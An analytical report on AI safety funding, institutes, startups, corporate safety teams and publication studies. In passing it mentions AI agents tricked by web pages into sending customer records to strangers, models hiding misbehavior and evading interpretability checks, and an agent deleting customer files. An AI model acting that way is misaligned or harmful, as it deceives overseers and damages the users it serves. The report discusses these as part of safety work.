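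A lawyer could apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Manifund, the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, one of its funders, include liability laws, datacenter certifications, labeling requirements, committees that can veto AI projects, and technical controls such as off-switches. The fund has also announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which staff from one leading AI company would help examine another's precautions under independent supervision. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders add $10 million.

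This prize is the clearest case in AI safety of large philanthropic money going to an organizational remedy. A judge only has to confirm that an inspection took place, which is easier than establishing whether inspections make anyone safer. The prize is difficult to win without the cooperation of at least two AI companies.

Humanity AI describes the danger of AI as social. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar, committed $500 million to it over five years to give people more say over how AI affects them. Its priorities are democracy, education, work, culture and personal security, so a labor union or civil rights group would find far more to apply for than a team of interpretability researchers. The money averages $100 million a year, almost three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, yet neither public tally includes it. AI safety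 money looks mostly technical in those tallies partly because the compilers left out funders who see the danger as social.

Eligibility rules also limit who can get a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money for an independent researcher unless a charity agrees to receive it on the researcher's behalf. Applicants normally also need to win a small advance grant from one of about 40 people chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers. More than 95 percent of the applications that reached full review in past rounds had won one, so this earlier, less visible choice probably has a considerable effect on who gets funded.

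The fund's tracks offer a rare test of whether labels or reviewers matter more. Applicants can mark a proposal as relevant to freedom (avoiding concentrations of authority), fairness (helping people who lack power), both or neither. Each theme has three reviewers and the main track has six others, but every reviewer can assess every eligible proposal.

In 2025 the fund expected to give $2–4 million through the freedom reviewers, but they directed $13.99 million. Proposals marked only for freedom received $1.11 million. The fairness reviewers directed $1.8 million, slightly less than planned. The freedom reviewers gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1,561,000, and the main reviewers gave it $46,000. For the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford, the fairness reviewers recommended $318,000, the freedom reviewers $7,000 and the main reviewers nothing.

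Some of these differences come from the fund's method, in which each reviewer estimates how much good the next dollar would do. Once one reviewer has met a group's needs, another has less reason to add money. Tallinn also decides how much weight each reviewer gets. But judging by these numbers, an applicant's choice of label probably had little effect compared with the choice of reviewers. The tracks are not technical, organizational and legal labels, so this evidence applies to those labels only by analogy.

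Even fewer people may decide at Coefficient, where a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Hiring one person with a background in law or management could therefore affect what gets funded more than rewriting a call for proposals would.

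The size of a grant reflects the cost of the work as well as the funder's priorities. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. Coefficient says it encourages grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. Legal work also requires salaries, but not thousands of chips. As with the redesign of the shuttle's joint, technical work would take a large share of the money even if funders thought legal work was equally important.

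This also fits poorly with the economic account of technical bias, which attributes that bias to the need for a product to sell. Coefficient doesn't need to make a profit from Resolution, yet its biggest bet is on technical research. It may believe that the research has better prospects, as the tractability account suggests. Or it may be short of staff and so prefer organizations that can absorb a lot of money at once. This is also plausible, since the foundation says staff time is the main limit on its work.

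### Institutes that changed their names

Governments could choose how to label AI safety when they set up the first AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the three earliest, in Britain, the United States and Japan. All three were technical bodies with no power to regulate, and they mainly tested AI models or prepared to. The British institute had dozens of researchers, and the American one had about a dozen staff. Both recruited well-known technical people, including Irving in Britain and Paul Christiano in the United States.

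According to Araujo and colleagues, a narrow technical mandate helped the AI safety institutes attract talent and avoid political fights. Critics said the institutes neglected fairness and bias, duplicated the work of standards bodies and were too close to the companies whose models they tested. Governments could have chosen a different mandate, as the EU did for its AI Office. The office also tests models and has an AI safety unit, but it enforces a law, which gives lawyers and regulators work that the other institutes didn't have.

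The sequence of events in Britain fits reverse causation, in which funding and staffing shape the label, better than it fits the three steps. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to help the country build and adopt safe AI. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, the AI Safety Institute in November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The original money and much of the technical staff came before "safety" appeared in the name.

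With the last name change, the government said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics had already complained in 2024 that AI safety institutes neglected bias, so this was a smaller change than it appears. The institute was also already testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Five months after the name change, it launched the Alignment Project, which suggests that "security" had not replaced the older concern about controlling AI.

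Cyber risk has become a larger part of UK AISI's work since its name changed, but AI models have changed too. In April 2026, one became the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, a result the institute would presumably have paid attention to under any name. UK AISI still describes what it has built in the past two years as a "technical stack" for evaluating advanced AI.

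In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told the center to act as industry's main contact in government, test for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and resist burdensome foreign regulation. The American remit changed more than the British one, especially on regulation. Yet CAISI now works with DARPA and NSF on AI Forge, a program that pays universities for research on interpretability, control and robustness, with awards of about $1.5 million. Technical safety researchers can therefore still get funding if they accept the new terminology.

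The budget figures don't show that either renaming caused a cut or an increase. The American institute had $10 million for 2024–25, but the public tallies include no comparable figure for CAISI. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million for the British institute until 2030, but its annual budget in the historical dataset is about £50 million. At that rate £100 million would last two years, so either the government has added money or the two figures measure different things.

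### Did existential risk take money from present harms?

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued that stressing hypothetical existential harms shifts resources away from existing ones. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether this shift happens, because they measured readers' concern and not grants.

Attention to existential risk jumped in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and several public warnings from AI researchers. Three groups that work on present harms and depend on large foundations still renewed their grants for more money, which suggests that the new attention did not quickly draw money away from such work. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the yearly rate from $114,000 to about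 $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalized communities, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. MacArthur increased its two-year grant to AI for the People, a racial justice group, from $200,000 to $350,000.

These are only three groups, and foundations may have settled some of the 2023 grants before the warnings appeared. Later commitments fit the same pattern on a larger scale. In November 2023 ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and Humanity AI followed with $500 million in 2025. The alarm about extinction may have reduced this funding, but it may also have increased it, because the same events made AI a subject that every large foundation needed a position on.

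Diversion would be easier to see at a funder that supports work on both extinction and fairness, and so has to choose between them, than at Ford or MacArthur, neither of which was a major funder of work on extinction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes close to being such a funder. Its fairness reviewers directed 5 percent of the money ($1.8 million) in 2025 and 13 percent ($8.0 million) in the main round of 2026. The increase is slight evidence against diversion, but the fund gained a second funder in between, and its fairness reviewers can also support work on catastrophic risks.

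Coefficient's billion dollars is the largest sum that could have gone elsewhere. The foundation supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare. If its spending on AI has displaced other work, that work is more likely to be malaria prevention than research on biased hiring software. However, Coefficient says it is also increasing its global health grants this year.

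## Investment and hiring

Under the economic account, venture capital should favor technical work more strongly than grants do, because investors need a return and foundations don't. The historical dataset includes $268.5 million of investment in five AI safety startups. Protect AI ($108.5 million), HiddenLayer ($50 million) and Lakera ($20 million) sell protection against attacks on AI systems. Gray Swan ($40 million) tests AI agents and sells protection for them, and Goodfire ($50 million) does interpretability research.

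This total is too low because the dataset, which runs to June 2026, leaves out Goodfire's next round. That round raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The total also combines Protect AI's $108.5 million, raised over several rounds, with four single-round amounts.

Three more deals followed that year. Alice, which tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, raised $140 million in August (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz*). Harmonic Security, whose software helps companies oversee how their employees use AI, raised $50 million in October (Lagonsin, 2026, *Harmonic Security raises USD $50 million in Series B*). Dante Security, which traces the AI agents in a workplace and assigns each one a human owner, raised $10 million in November (Dina, 2026, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI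 agents accountable*). Together with Goodfire's round, these deals come to $350 million, more than the dataset's total for all years.

The table also lists Irregular and AIUC. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, and *Partnering with Irregular*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes it as a security lab for frontier AI. AIUC sells insurance, audits and certification for AI agents and has raised $15 million, according to NeuronFeed's directory *All AI Safety startups*.

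| What the company sells | Companies | Investment, in millions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Goodfire | $200 | 28% |
| Testing of models and agents | Alice, Irregular, Gray Swan | $260 | 36% |
| Security for AI systems | Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Lakera | $178.5 | 25% |
| Oversight of AI use at work | Harmonic, Dante | $60 | 8% |
| Auditing and insurance | AIUC | $15 | 2% |

About 90 percent of this money went to technical products. By comparison, between 27 and 32 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to groups that work mainly on law and policy. The gap is in the direction the economic account predicts, but ten companies that made the news are not a representative sample of the market. *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, by New Market Pitch, which sells market research, counts 33 deals worth over $817 million between the start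 of 2025 and March 2026. More than half of that money went to five companies.

Any total also depends heavily on which companies count as safety companies. NeuronFeed's directory lists Anthropic as an AI safety startup that has raised $133.1 billion, roughly 500 times the dataset's figure for the whole field. It also lists Recursive Superintelligence, which is building self-improving AI systems and which many safety researchers would consider a source of risk.

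Security startups attract investors partly because large companies buy them. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025, and Check Point bought Lakera, so the startups' investors could get their money back within a few years. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026) finds the strongest funding closest to deployment, where a customer already has an AI system and a problem with it. An investor would have more trouble finding a buyer for an organizational fix, such as a better way to run a hospital.

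Interpretability is a more surprising success with investors. The historical dataset lists only about $1 million in grants for it, but this must miss a lot, because funders often put such work under broader headings and AI companies pay for much of it themselves. Goodfire offers to let people "understand and edit" models that are otherwise black boxes, which could appeal even to customers who don't care about catastrophe, such as a bank that just wants fewer mistakes.

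Selling to customers like that may change the research. Goodfire also wants to use interpretability during training to shape what a model learns. Some safety researchers object that a model trained to score well on an interpretability tool may keep its faults in a form the tool can't detect. The tool would then be less useful as an independent check, even if using it in training made the product better.

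### When an organizational remedy becomes software

A company can find what sounds like a technical problem and sell an organizational remedy for it. Dante found that web pages could trick AI agents, and its product is meant to ensure that if an agent starts sending customer records to a stranger, someone at the company using the agent knows whose job it is to stop it.

A company with thousands of AI agents needs software to keep a reliable list of them and their owners, and a vendor can sell the same software to every customer. But the software can't give owners enough time to supervise their agents, or protect an owner who shuts down a profitable one. Before the Challenger accident, NASA knew which manager was responsible for the shuttle's boosters, and that manager kept waiving the launch constraint, so a register of owners would not have helped much.

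Harmonic's product, which Lagonsin reports more than 100 companies use, has a related limit. It monitors employees for their managers, but managers were the people who most needed monitoring before the Challenger launch. Few executives will buy software that lets junior staff overrule them, so the organizational remedies that become products will tend to be those that don't reduce senior people's power.

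The jobs don't necessarily go to experts on organizations either. Harmonic plans to spend its new money on engineers and salespeople. A startup that turns the remedy into software still needs programmers, although under the three-step account we would expect an organizational label to bring in people who understand management.

Insurance is the more promising product for organizational reform, because an insurer profits when its customers have fewer accidents, whether a new device or a change in procedure prevents them. Suppose a shop's AI agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, which is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Having an employee approve large refunds costs the shop $20,000 a year in staff time and halves the risk, which reduces the expected loss by $50,000. The insurer can cut the shop's premium by $35,000 and keep the other $15,000. After paying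 for the employee's time, the shop also comes out $15,000 ahead.

Insurers of AI agents face the same obstacles as early cyber-insurers, since liability is often unclear and one faulty model could lead many customers to claim at once. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. That could help specialists such as AIUC, since customers would need separate cover for AI. But insurance can only address smaller harms, because no insurer can pay out after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

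Auditing has a different weakness, which Ross Anderson identified in software security. The company being tested often chooses and pays the tester. Alice's customers include companies whose models it tests. Companies that pay for hard tests probably want to fix some of the faults Alice finds, but Alice may be less willing to publish results that would delay a release. Demand for outside checks should grow anyway, because six companies have agreed under the White House Accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to a December 2026 Reuters report.

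Miles Brundage launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 with about $7.5 million. AVERI works on standards for such audits and does not sell audits. This avoids the conflict of interest but leaves AVERI dependent on donors. Alice raised about 19 times AVERI's funding in one round.

### A funder that gives its shares away

A foundation that invests in safety companies can have a conflict of interest if it also pays for policy work. Suppose it owns 5 percent of a testing company worth $400 million, and a group it funds persuades the government to require outside tests. If the company's value doubles, the foundation's shares go from $20 million to $40 million. The rule may still be good, but opponents will have a reason to distrust the group's advice.

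Coefficient Giving described its policy on this in a post on October 22, 2026, which Manifund summarizes. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, will keep shares in the AI and biosecurity companies Coefficient invests in, and the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". Coefficient wants to invest because it thinks some of the most important safety work happens at for-profit companies.

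Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to Manifund, although grants will remain its main way of giving. Safety companies may therefore get much more philanthropic money without the foundation having a direct financial reason to favor rules that help them.

The policy does not fully remove the conflict. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If it planned to give the charity $100 million and the shares turned out to be worth $40 million, it could give $60 million in cash and spend the other $40 million on something else, so it would still benefit from the shares. Coefficient could prevent this by deciding its malaria grants without counting the shares. Its staff will also want their investments to succeed because they picked them.

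The donors' other wealth may create a bigger conflict. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic also took part. All four fund AI safety work, directly or through their foundations. The Next Web argues that safety philanthropy depends on the same handful of AI companies whether the money comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets.

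This larger exposure could pull policy in the opposite direction. A hypothetical donor has $3 billion in AI companies and a $20 million stake in a testing firm. A strict safety law that doubles the testing firm's value but cuts the AI companies' value by 10 percent would earn the donor $20 million and cost them $300 million. Coefficient's policy addresses the stake in the testing firm. A donor who gives away most of their money may not care much about either the gain or the loss.

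The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, partly because of what its managers described as institutional friction around grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related work. Halcyon Futures funds both nonprofits and companies, with grants of up to $3 million for new nonprofits and investments in companies that are usually no more than $5 million but sometimes much larger.

Philanthropists are also borrowing the methods of investors. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". According to Manifund, it offers "pre-seed", "seed" and "scale" funding, from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This funding suits someone starting an organization better than a safety officer who wants more authority inside an existing company.

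Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, sees setting guardrails for AI as a natural job for philanthropy because government moves more slowly. Berger also says in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. But AI companies employ many safety researchers, and how a company describes a problem affects whom it hires.

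### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It called this task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and encouraged machine learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on alignment. The advertised jobs were for research engineers, research scientists and research managers. That December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for outside research on the same problem.

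OpenAI's actions match the three steps of the claim about labels, in order: it described the problem as technical, said which experts could solve it, and offered them jobs and money. It said it was consulting experts from other fields about related social problems. But OpenAI was already a company of machine learning researchers, and one of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist, so it may have chosen the description to fit the people it had.

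OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. The wording was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its supply every year after that:

- If the team gets 20 units every year, its share starts at 20 percent and falls to 2.5 percent in the fourth year.
- If the team gets 20 units in total, or 5 a year, its share starts at 5 percent and falls to about 0.6 percent.

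Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had closed the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

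Leike led a technical team, but his explanation is organizational. Advances in machine learning would not have given the team more say over how the company used its computers. The technical label apparently helped with recruitment, but it did not protect the team's budget once the team had to compete with products. Leike soon joined Anthropic to lead similar research, so the expertise was still valued elsewhere after one employer had given up on the team.

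OpenAI then closed two teams whose work was less technical. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led it, left and later started AVERI. The other team, Mission Alignment, worked to promote the company's mission among staff and the public. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, after about 16 months, and reassigned its six or seven members.

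### Cuts to trust and safety

Trust and safety is the tech industry's name for work on abuse of a product, such as harassment, fraud and child exploitation. Moderators, policy writers, investigators and engineers all do this work, so it doesn't fit any one of the three labels.

The best figures on staff cuts come from X, formerly Twitter, because Australia's online safety regulator legally required the company to provide them. From Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022 to May 2023, X's trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell 30 percent, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of engineers in that work fell 80 percent, from 279 to 55. If the company had only wanted to keep control by favoring technical remedies, it would have had no reason to cut engineers hardest. But engineers cost more than contract moderators, so the company may have cut them hardest just because that saved the most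 money per person.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and helped product teams work out how the company's principles should affect their products. Microsoft cut the team to about seven in October 2022, and the news site Platformer reported in March 2023 that it had laid off the rest. Microsoft still had an office that wrote rules for responsible AI, and said that the number of people working on responsible AI across the company grew from about 350 in May 2023 to more than 400 by the end of the year. Many of these people also had other duties.

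Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features. Product teams had needed a human reviewer's approval, which was an organizational check. Under the plan, they would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an automated decision, so a technical remedy would replace an organizational one without anyone redefining the risk.

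### What replaced the old teams

OpenAI now divides safety work among several groups instead of putting long-term alignment in one team. Its alignment researchers have trained models to reason about safety rules before answering. In 2025 they also worked with Apollo Research, an evaluation group, on training that cut hidden misbehavior about 30-fold but did not eliminate it. Another group, Preparedness, tests for dangerous capabilities. As an organizational remedy, a committee of board members has been able to delay releases over safety concerns since 2024.

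In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post. The job combined technical knowledge of threats with managing tests and advising on releases. Safety jobs would be hard to count by type from their titles, because one person can do both technical and organizational work, as in this post.

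Some trust and safety skills moved to outside suppliers. Alice, formerly ActiveFence, started by helping online platforms find harmful content and now sells tests of AI models. It had experts on how people abuse online services before generative AI created a new market for their skills. This one company's history fits reverse causation well, since the skills came first and the description of the work followed the demand. Other companies have set up new internal teams, such as the one Meta created in 2025 for "superintelligence alignment and safety".

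### Counting safety staff

No leading AI company appears to publish regular counts of its safety staff by type. The available figures come from a regulator, the companies themselves, reporters and former employees. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) and that departures had left about 16. In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the AI safety field by listing its organizations and guessing the number of full-time staff at each.

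| Group | Change | Period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, all trust and safety staff | 4,062 to 2,849 | October 2022 to May 2023 | Answers to a regulator |
| X, trust and safety engineers | 279 to 55 | October 2022 to May 2023 | Answers to a regulator |
| Microsoft, people working on responsible AI | About 350 to over 400 | May to December 2023 | Company statements |
| OpenAI, researchers on general AI safety | About 30 to 16 | During 2024 | Former employee's estimate |
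| AI safety field, technical | About 300 to 600 | 2022 to 2025 | McAleese's estimate |
| AI safety field, non-technical | About 100 to 500 | 2022 to 2025 | McAleese's estimate |

If McAleese's figures are roughly right, technical jobs doubled while non-technical jobs grew fivefold, rising from a quarter of the field to almost half. This is evidence against the idea that a technical label keeps non-technical people out. But "non-technical" includes people who run training programs and events as well as those who work on law and policy, and the count of people inside AI companies is partly guesswork.

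Job advertisements are easier to collect than headcounts, but they are poor evidence of what a company values. One advertisement can fill several posts, and an employer may remove an advertisement after hiring someone or after dropping the plan. Manifund, which monitors safety funders' job listings, noted that the OpenAI Foundation had removed advertisements for a program director in formal methods (mathematical proof about software) and a chief of staff for AI resilience. It isn't possible to tell from the removals alone whether the foundation filled these posts or dropped them. Counting advertisements would also miss researchers who move into safety from another team at the same company, as Sutskever did.

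### Did the engineers or the label come first?

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps research on safety and interpretability in-house because it has both public benefit and "for-profit value". In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a new fund that can pay for other things, such as large donations or direct help for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

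This split fits the economic account. An interpretability researcher can get a job at Anthropic because the work also helps the business, while someone who wants to help displaced workers may have to apply for a grant. The split depends on the work's commercial value rather than on whether the problem is called technical. Anthropic does also fund work that doesn't lead to a product, and has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs.

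Companies also tend to give what they already have. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This is a big contribution to technical research, but it is of little use to a lawyer studying liability. Mercor, which supplies experts to train AI models, has a $5 million safety fund that can provide support in the form of time from experts on its own platform. Startups that sell AI training data can't apply. In both cases the donor's business helps determine which remedies get support, which is consistent with reverse causation.

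A company could also prefer technical remedies because they let it keep control. If its engineers make a model better at refusing dangerous requests, executives still decide when to release it, whereas a law could give that decision to an inspector. This gives companies a motive to call problems technical even when an outside check would work equally well.

The desire to keep control is a plausible motive, but companies' behavior does not always fit it. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law passed in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a plan, so the law took away less of its control than a licensing system would have. X cut most of its safety engineers, and OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay releases. Because that committee is part of OpenAI, it is weaker evidence against the motive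 than accepting an outside regulator would be.

Private company records could show much more clearly whether a problem's label influenced hiring or the reverse. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, and reviewers first blame the lack of an approval step. If the company then creates a post for someone to redesign approvals, the label probably influenced the hire. But if the reviewers first leave the cause open while the engineering department has three unfilled posts, and then blame the software in their final version, the available posts probably influenced the label. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need dated drafts of incident reviews and staffing requests, including requests that managers refused.

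A company that assigns incident reviews to whoever is on duty could create a fair test by accident, because some similar incidents will go to engineers and others to lawyers or operations managers. Comparing the company's hires after each review would show whether the reviewer's background affected whom it hired. The company would need enough incidents and would have to know that the serious ones didn't all go to the same people.

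Very little of this evidence is public. The account of Superalignment's computing power comes from anonymous sources and Leike's posts, not from OpenAI's own computing records. Lawsuits sometimes force companies to release more, as when Musk's suit against OpenAI made emails from the company's early years public. Anthropic is now a public company, and US securities rules generally require it to report how many people it employs, but not how many work on safety.

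Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. The companies describe these arrangements to the EU's AI Office but only have to publish summaries, so European regulators may see more than the public does.

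## What academic researchers study

Research papers are public and name their authors, so they are easier to count than safety jobs at AI companies. Most counts so far compare AI safety with AI ethics instead of using the labels technical and organizational. In these counts, AI safety mostly means keeping capable systems reliable and under control, while AI ethics mostly means fairness, accountability and the harm AI does now.

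### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately the two groups work. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them in three stages:

1. They chose 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". At least one keyword appeared in 11,831 papers.
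2. A language model read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.
3. They divided each paper's safety matches by all its keyword matches. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed.

In the version of their study published in 2026, Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 that mixed the two. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

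They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Of all the pairs of researchers who had written a paper together, 83.1 percent were from the same camp. If researchers ignored the camps when choosing co-authors, the figure would be about 51 percent, by a rough calculation from the published percentages.

The method creates part of this gap because it labels researchers using the same papers that link them as coauthors. Someone with only safety keywords cannot have written a paper with someone who has only ethics keywords, since the joint paper would count toward both their scores. Any link between the camps must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. People with mixed records make up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the analysis, which excludes anyone with only one paper. The published percentages are consistent with each other only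 if the analysis assigned each person with a mixed record to one camp.

A second map avoids this problem by linking papers that share an author, since a paper's label doesn't depend on who else its authors work with. On that map, 71.2 percent of the links joined papers from the same camp, compared with about 52 percent by chance. The divide looks real but smaller than the headline figure suggests. Two topics within safety might look just as separate, because most researchers specialize, but Roytburg and Miller did not make that comparison.

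They also write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps. In the results, the 5 percent refers to the best-connected authors, about 228 people, rather than to papers. These people appear on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller compared this with two artificial networks, one in which they shuffled the camp labels at random and one in which they rearranged the links but kept each person's number of co-authors.

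| Network | Chains through the top 1% of authors | Chains through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Links rearranged | 38.3% | 77.0% |

With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the top 5 percent of authors still carried 86.4 percent of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics. The same explanation applies to the paper's warning that the connections are fragile. Removing the 200 best-connected authors reduced the top 5 percent's share to 50.8 percent with the real labels and 47.5 percent with shuffled ones.

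Distance between researchers in the co-author network is slightly better evidence of a divide. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics were connected this closely, so ethics researchers were a little farther from one another than from safety researchers.

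The two camps only partly match the technical and organizational labels. The keyword lists put regulation and the removal of bias under ethics, and arms races under safety. A paper on retraining a face recognition system to make fewer mistakes on dark skin is technical, but it would probably count as ethics. A proposal for a treaty to prevent an AI arms race seeks a legal remedy, but it could count as safety. Also, most of the twelve conferences are in computer science. The data would not include a law review article on liability or a management journal's study of how companies treat staff who raise concerns. The divide between the camps therefore can't show whether a technical label keeps lawyers or management scholars out.

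### Many risks, mostly technical remedies

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research papers to check whether AI safety is mainly about existential risk, as its reputation suggests. On November 1, 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them.

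The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data or unusual inputs. The smallest covered undesirable behavior and included the papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that the field is much broader than its reputation suggests and continues older traditions of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to defining the field either by catastrophe or as a branch of engineering.

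The search terms influenced the result. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if it tolerates bad data, so the search could pick up researchers who would never say they work on AI safety, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive. They also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about existential risk publish a lot of their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A review of journals and conferences will therefore make existential risk look like a smaller part of the field than it is.

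The research also covers a wider range of risks than of remedies. The largest group of methods was algorithms that the researchers had built and tested, and purely philosophical work was one of the smaller groups. A field can therefore take on many new risks without involving lawyers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expect a broader definition to bring in more people and possibly more funding, which resembles the three-step claim, but their review contains no evidence about funding.

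Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the remedies proposed in the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Safety papers most often proposed making systems more robust. Ethics papers most often proposed making systems fairer, and many were also interested in governance and legal compliance. Ethics researchers often involved the people an AI system affects, which safety researchers almost never did. When both camps wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, ethics researchers wanted people to be able to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted to prevent the failure.

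Of all the publication studies, this one comes closest to showing that a label and a preferred remedy go together. But the ethics papers came from two conferences, while many of the safety papers came from a list of research groups that included OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Those companies employ many engineers and would probably produce technical papers whatever they called the problem. The two camps' papers have also become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools account for some of this. They note that funding may be a main cause of open hostility between the camps, but they did not study funding.

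### How newcomers learn what counts as serious

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) addresses how people come to join one camp, which counts of papers can't show. The researchers describe what they call an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

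Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the AI safety community and producing its knowledge support each other. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. The student learns which problems count as serious, and whose work to trust, before applying for any job or grant. That would explain how a label could affect who counts as competent. But they also say that grants from the FTX Future Fund strengthened the community and spread its influence, so their account is consistent with money shaping the ideas too.

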